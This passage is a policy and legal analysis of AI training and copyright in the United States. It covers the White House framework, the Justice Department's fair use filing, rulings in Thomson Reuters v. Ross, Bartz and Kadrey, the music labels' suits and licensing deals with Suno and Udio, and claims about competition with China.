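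This request would rule out proposals from both sides, including the Authors Alliance's amendment to section 107 and the songwriters' presumption against fair use. Two days before the AI Action Plan appeared, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that, according to Publishers Weekly, would let creators sue companies that trained on their works without explicit consent. The bill would largely take the question away from the courts. But the White House did not show the restraint it asked of Congress, because it gave its own answer in the same paragraph.

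The White House's main concession to rights owners was on collective licensing. Competitors who agree on a common price can break antitrust law, so independent publishers or songwriters take a legal risk if they bargain with an AI company as a group. The White House suggested that Congress consider letting them do so "without incurring antitrust liability", but said any such law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required".

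The proposal is close to the collective bargaining that Music Creators North America had requested, and it would help individual songwriters more than the largest record companies. It is also compatible with the coalition's wish that the government not set prices. Its value depends heavily on how courts rule on fair use. If training is fair use, a developer can refuse to negotiate and use any recording it can lawfully obtain. The group would then have little to sell except convenience, better files or material that is not publicly available.

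The framework also affects the two bills that the coalition supported. The White House asked Congress to consider a federal law against unauthorised AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, news reporting and other protected speech. This is the purpose of the NO FAKES Act, although the White House did not name the bill. Congress had not passed such a law by September 2026, when the Justice Department said the president was still encouraging it to consider one.

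The TRAIN Act now has a House version, but the administration has not given it comparable support. The framework does not propose disclosing training data to copyright owners. Supporters of the bill can argue that it respects the White House's request to Congress, because it leaves fair use to the courts.

The Motion Picture Association, Hollywood's main lobby group, quickly endorsed the framework's recommendations and singled out the approach to copyright, according to TheWrap's *MPA Endorses Trump's National AI Plan, Pushes for Copyright Protections*. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said that strong copyright protection and innovation were "mutually reinforcing", much as the music coalition had argued a year earlier. The endorsement suggests that a large group of rights owners could accept an unfavourable official opinion as long as judges made the final decision.

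### The Justice Department goes to court

On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice presented the administration's opinion to one of those judges, Sidney Stein in New York, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). Stein is hearing the combined lawsuits of the *New York Times*, other publishers and book authors against OpenAI, which had asked the government to weigh in on litigation. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the filing as apparently the first direct federal intervention in the AI training cases.

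In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) called the Justice Department's filing "a huge victory for OpenAI" and agreed with most of it, which is unsurprising given his earlier submission in favour of fair use. He also noted that the judge is free to ignore the filing.

On transformative use, the department addressed only training, which it distinguished from acquiring works and producing output. It argued that OpenAI copies articles so that a model can learn statistical patterns in vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. It said the purpose is to build an interactive tool, whereas articles are written to entertain or educate readers. The department compared this with *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court allowed exact copying of code because it helped programmers create something new.

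The *Times* alleges that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles. The department argues that a court should judge such outputs as a use separate from the training, and that they have no bearing on whether the training was fair. It does not defend the way developers acquire works, so the publishers' complaint about pirated books remains open.

Under the market dilution theory, AI output harms a work's market by flooding it with competing material, even if no output copies the work. A federal judge in California had endorsed the theory in a 2025 case against Meta, in remarks that did not decide the case, and the Copyright Office had taken a similar view. The department rejected the theory, arguing that lost sales count under the fourth fair use factor only when the new material substitutes for the author's protected expression. Nobody owns a genre, so a new article that resembles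 no existing one competes lawfully.

The department gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argued that if training and output were a single use, Didion would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. The example is a good objection to charging for influence, but it leaves out the scale on which the dilution theory depends, since one novelist could not flood the market for fiction.

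Rights holders can also cite the wording of section 107, which refers to the effect of a use on a work's market or value and does not require the competing material to resemble the work. The department relied mainly on *Authors Guild v. Google* for the narrower reading. That case concerned a book search tool that could not write new books, so the judges had no reason to consider dilution.

The department added that rewriting copyright principles for a new technology is "best left to the People and their elected representatives". Six months earlier, the White House had asked Congress not to interfere with the courts on fair use, though it left room for Congress to act later if the precedents revealed gaps. For now, Congress and the courts each have a reason to send rights holders to the other.

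The Copyright Office's view was awkward for the government because the office is the federal body that specialises in copyright. Trump had dismissed its head, Shira Perlmutter, in the same week in May 2025 that the office published its report on AI training. Complete Music Update reported that her lawyers said she was dismissed partly to stop her advising Congress on AI. The U.S. Department of Justice called the report's reasoning "threadbare" and told the judge that he owed the report no deference, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that judges must interpret statutes for themselves, a principle that applies equally to the department's own interpretation.

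The department warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, which would give them an oligopoly. Most of the fees would go to old media companies with large archives. The News/Media Alliance had already addressed the concern about affordability in 2025 by pointing to smaller AI companies that were exploring licences.

The department's argument was more modest than Trump's or OpenAI's. In a footnote, it took "no position on whether a licensing regime would be financially or logistically feasible" and said only that compulsory payment would at least slow innovation and disadvantage American companies against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright. Sag, who had already dismissed licensing at the scale of the largest language models, thought the department should have gone further.

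**National security.** The department cited a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that failure to adopt AI could hinder national security. The office had listed security uses of AI such as analysing intelligence, improving weapons and recommending targets. The department concluded that legal rules that make it much harder to build an AI industry threaten security and help foreign adversaries. The uses are real, but they do not show how much a licensing requirement would hold the industry back, and the department had declined to say whether the industry could bear such a requirement.

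Some of these arguments apply to music better than others. The department wrote about language models trained on text, which have uses that song generators lack, such as analysing intelligence reports. Record companies can also argue that generated songs and recordings are much closer in purpose than chatbots and newspaper articles are. The department's reasoning on market dilution, however, would apply directly to music. Under that reasoning, a generated ballad that resembled no particular recording would cause no harm that counts under the fourth factor, no matter how many listeners it drew away from human musicians.

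## How the rival claims have fared in court and in the market

Since March 2025, US courts have ruled on some of the claims made in the consultation, and record companies have signed licensing deals with some of the AI companies they were suing. The two sides had disagreed on whether existing law requires licences for training, whether AI output harms the market for music, whether licensing is workable, and whether requiring it would hand China the lead in AI.

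### Does training need a licence?

The music coalition had relied on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from the opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, Ross hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant", so the software could learn what a good answer looks like. The memo writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service a year later, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

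In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the questions with the headnotes and the opinions, and found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he decided the second and third fair use factors for Ross but the fourth, market effect, for Thomson Reuters, and rejected the defence overall. He found harm to the market for legal research and to a potential market for AI training data. He considered it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had used that data to train its own tools.

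On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling, becoming the first federal appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. Ross argued that it used the headnotes only for training and never showed them to customers. The judges treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product and found the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*).

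The decision supports the coalition on two points. Using copied works for training does not by itself establish fair use, and a market for training licences can count even while it is still forming. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, the court found that the market for headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". That title overstates the ruling, because the judges also relied on Ross's plan to compete directly with Westlaw.

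The coalition's broader claim, that the case confirmed a need for licences, is still wrong. Ross's software was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions, so the judges did not have to consider a model that produces original text or music. The decision also does not bind courts in New York, Massachusetts or California, where the main suits against AI developers are pending.

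The comparison with music helps both sides. Songs are more creative than headnotes, which helps the labels on the second fair use factor, and a song generator's output competes with recordings. But a generator also creates new expression, so its developer has a better claim to a transformative purpose than Ross had.

Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance welcomed the court's reasoning in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Ross said it intended to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

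Developers have done better in the cases about generative AI. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco each ruled for the developer on training language models with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, but held that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) emphasises this distinction. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users, so Alsup did not decide whether that would be lawful.

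Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. He wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, and he considered market dilution the most promising argument for future plaintiffs. The ruling therefore helps other developers only if the plaintiffs suing them also fail to prove market harm.

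Both California judges refused to count the loss of a training licence fee as market harm, and Chhabria found the argument circular. The Third Circuit did count a potential market for training data in the Ross case. The rulings are compatible because Ross's use was barely transformative, while the California judges considered the developers' uses highly transformative. But if other courts count lost fees in cases about generative models, every licence a label signs will strengthen its lawsuits.

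In its May 2025 report, the Copyright Office took a position between the two sides, finding that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. On music, it was more favourable to the labels. It reasoned that a developer who trains a model on sound recordings to generate new ones is aiming at the same listeners, so the use is at best modestly transformative. It considered the purpose more transformative if the same model were used to remove distortion from old recordings. The report does not bind judges, but it addresses song generators more directly than any of the three rulings.

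No US court has yet decided whether training a music generator is fair use. The most relevant pending cases stood as follows in the autumn of 2026:

| Case | Works at issue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| News publishers and others v. OpenAI, New York | 10.8 million works claimed by publishers | Awaiting a fair use ruling on 2 November |
| Universal and Sony labels v. Suno, Massachusetts | 560 recordings, and 60,202 more in a second suit | Motions that could decide the first case due by 22 June 2027 |
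| Sony v. Udio, New York | Thousands of recordings in a second suit | Unsettled in June; second suit filed in July |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic, California | Lyrics to 499 songs, and to over 20,000 in a second suit | Fair use hearings in October; second suit dismissed on 4 November, with permission to amend |

In the OpenAI case, both sides have attracted outside support. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither party. The foundation argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. A judge could adopt this distinction, which would leave publishers with a claim over ChatGPT's answers but not over its training.

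The lyrics case may produce the first American fair use ruling about music, although it concerns words rather than recordings. The publishers have asked Judge Eumi Lee to find that Anthropic infringed their lyrics both in training Claude and in its output. On 21 October Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but nine days later called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

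The Suno case is the closest test of what the RIAA told the White House. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admits training its models on millions of recordings and taking audio from YouTube with a downloading tool. Getting the kind of disclosure the TRAIN Act would require is therefore no longer the main obstacle for these labels. The dispute is over fair use and how Suno obtained the files.

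The labels also argue that Suno bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical measure that makes its files harder to download. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits bypassing certain protections. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) lists whether that section covers the cipher as one of the questions in the case. The labels could win on that point without proving that training needs a licence, as the plaintiffs in *Bartz* benefited from the piracy finding after losing on training. The question that the coalition and the developers put to the White House will remain open until appeals courts rule on generative models or Congress changes the law. Under the Suno timetable, a decision on recorded music is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

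### Does AI output harm the market for music?

In a brief filed in the *Ross* appeal on 25 November 2025, the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association argued that AI services copy nearly all the music on the internet so that their output will sound "credibly similar in style and genre" to it. They said this output then floods streaming platforms, draws listeners away from human musicians and diverts royalties to "fictional bands".

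The brief illustrates the scale of the copying with Suno's own statement that it trained on essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. It uses figures from Deezer, a French streaming service that detects AI-generated tracks, to show the scale of the output. In November 2025 Deezer was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 34 per cent of daily deliveries. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the number had reached nearly 90,000 by July 2026, more than half of new uploads.

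These numbers show that AI music is cheap to make and that people are releasing a great deal of it, but they do not measure how many people listen to it. A streaming service normally divides a royalty pool according to plays, so a track that nobody plays earns nothing and takes no money directly from other musicians. If a service has a monthly pool of $1 million, and AI tracks make up half of new uploads but 0.5 per cent of plays, those tracks receive about $5,000.

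The 0.5 per cent is realistic for 2025, when Deezer estimated that fully AI-generated tracks accounted for about that share of its streams and that up to 70 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters use automated accounts to play tracks and collect royalties. This takes money from musicians if the service fails to detect it, but it is not evidence that listeners prefer generated songs. A platform can reduce the loss by refusing to pay for fake plays, whatever the courts decide about training.

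Deezer's figures may also understate the harm. They leave out songs that people make and play inside Suno or Udio, and jingles that advertisers generate instead of hiring a composer. The small share of plays in 2025 could grow. But upload counts cannot confirm the CISAC forecast that songwriters cited in the consultation.

Even good listening data would not settle the legal question. The labels would need to show that generated songs replaced plays or commissions that would otherwise have gone to human musicians. They may also need to link the loss to unlicensed training rather than to AI music in general. And they need a court to accept the theory of market dilution, which Chhabria favoured but Alsup did not. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. The court in *Ross* did not need the theory, because some of Westlaw's customers had moved to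 a direct rival.

Better evidence would come from comparing income before and after generators became popular, both in types of music they imitate well and in types they do not. Royalty records could show this for streaming, and licensing records could show it for advertising and background music. Suno's data on what users do with their songs would also help. The labels can seek such evidence in their lawsuit, and they have a strong reason to do so because it is central to the fourth factor. If they rely on the theory alone, they may lose, as the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did.

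### Is licensing workable?

In March 2025 the coalition could name only one music company that had licensed its catalogue for training, but within a year the three largest had done so. Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service. Warner settled with Udio and then with Suno in November. In a brief supporting the news publishers against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) also cites the major labels' agreements with the music start-up Klay, Universal's with the chipmaker Nvidia, and Universal's and Warner's with the AI company Stability AI. These deals show that AI companies can license commercial music.

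The deals also address competition from generated songs in a way that a fair use ruling could not. Udio stopped letting users download their work and agreed to keep songs made on its licensed service inside the platform, so those songs will not add to the uploads on Deezer. Warner's agreement with Suno was looser and allowed paying customers to download songs, but Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones.

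The settlements with Udio and Suno are weaker evidence of what a willing buyer would pay than Klay's licences, because the major labels were not suing Klay. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so the theoretical maximum for the 60,202 recordings in the second suit against Suno is about $9 billion. A company facing such a claim may sign a licence even if it believes that training is fair use.

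The licensing market is also incomplete. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and Sony had not settled with Udio by June 2026. A licence from Warner does not let Suno use a song if someone else owns other rights in it. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that Suno also lost a European case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. American fair use does not apply there, but the loss gives Suno another reason to license compositions as well as recordings.

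The coalition had not said how its members would share the proceeds, and they are now fighting over the money. The American Federation of Musicians, which signed the coalition's comments, has sued Universal and Warner over AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The dispute weakens the claim that licensing protects the people who make music, because a label can sign a deal without its musicians agreeing on their share. Licensing can still work for developers, who can leave the labels to pay the performers.

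The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz*, a case over books, which comes to about $3,100 a work before legal fees. Anthropic also agreed to destroy its pirated files. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Mills. Rights owners can fairly say that a leading developer was able to pay and that administrators could identify hundreds of thousands of books and their owners. But the settlement compensated authors for past piracy and did not license future training, and Alsup's ruling lets a developer buy and scan books without a licence.

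The settlement also covered works whose owners were fairly easy to identify. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. Anthropic had downloaded over seven million copies, many of them duplicates, and about 480,000 works qualified. Most web pages have no such number or registration, and many have no identifiable owner.

The music deals counter Google's complaint about lengthy negotiations, but only for recordings. They do not counter Matthew Sag's objection about the largest language models, and this is the main limit on the coalition's argument. Collective licensing might extend the market to smaller owners, though someone would still have to find them and divide the money.

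A commercial song generator that matched Suno using only licensed recordings would largely settle the question for music. The equivalent for general language models would be a leading model trained only on licensed, purchased and public domain text, with published costs. A successful licensed song generator would not prove that such a model is possible.

### Would licensing hand the lead to China?

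OpenAI predicted that Chinese developers would have unfettered access to data, and Trump said that China was not paying for it. Others have since repeated the argument in court. In March 2026 Ross told the Third Circuit that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross cited the government's heavy reliance on AI models, but its argument has the same gap as the Justice Department's security argument, and Ross's own product was a now-defunct legal search engine.

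Chinese law as written is less permissive than these statements imply. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe others' intellectual property. The permitted uses listed in its Copyright Law do not include a general exception for text and data mining. Japan and Singapore both have one, so their written law is more permissive for developers in this respect.

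Chinese courts have also ruled against AI services. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its service generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. It refused to order the deletion of training data because the company had not trained the model itself. In another Ultraman case, courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for helping users to infringe, but suggested that training could be lawful if its purpose was not to reproduce a work's original expression. These rulings give Chinese rights owners some protection against infringing output, but the law on training is unsettled in China, as it is in the United States.

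The evidence of what developers do in practice supports OpenAI more. In a 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that interprets images and text, researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, listed about a million e-books from the pirate library Anna's Archive among their training data. But Anthropic and Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, so this does not show that Chinese companies have better access. An advantage would come from enforcement, if American companies had to pay for such copying and Chinese companies did not.

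That difference now exists to some extent, since Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion and no Chinese developer is known to have paid anything comparable. Anthropic is still one of the leading developers, which is some evidence against OpenAI's prediction that the race would be "effectively over" if American companies lost fair use. It is limited evidence, because one payment for past copying is very different from a permanent licensing requirement. No US court has required licences for generative AI training in general, so the prediction hasn't been tested directly.

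To test the argument, researchers would need to know how much a model's performance falls without unlicensed works, and how the price of licences compares with what developers spend on computing and staff. Developers hold most of that information and have published little of it. The argument is weakest for music, because requiring developers to license recordings would raise costs for song generators but have little effect on the models that matter to national security.
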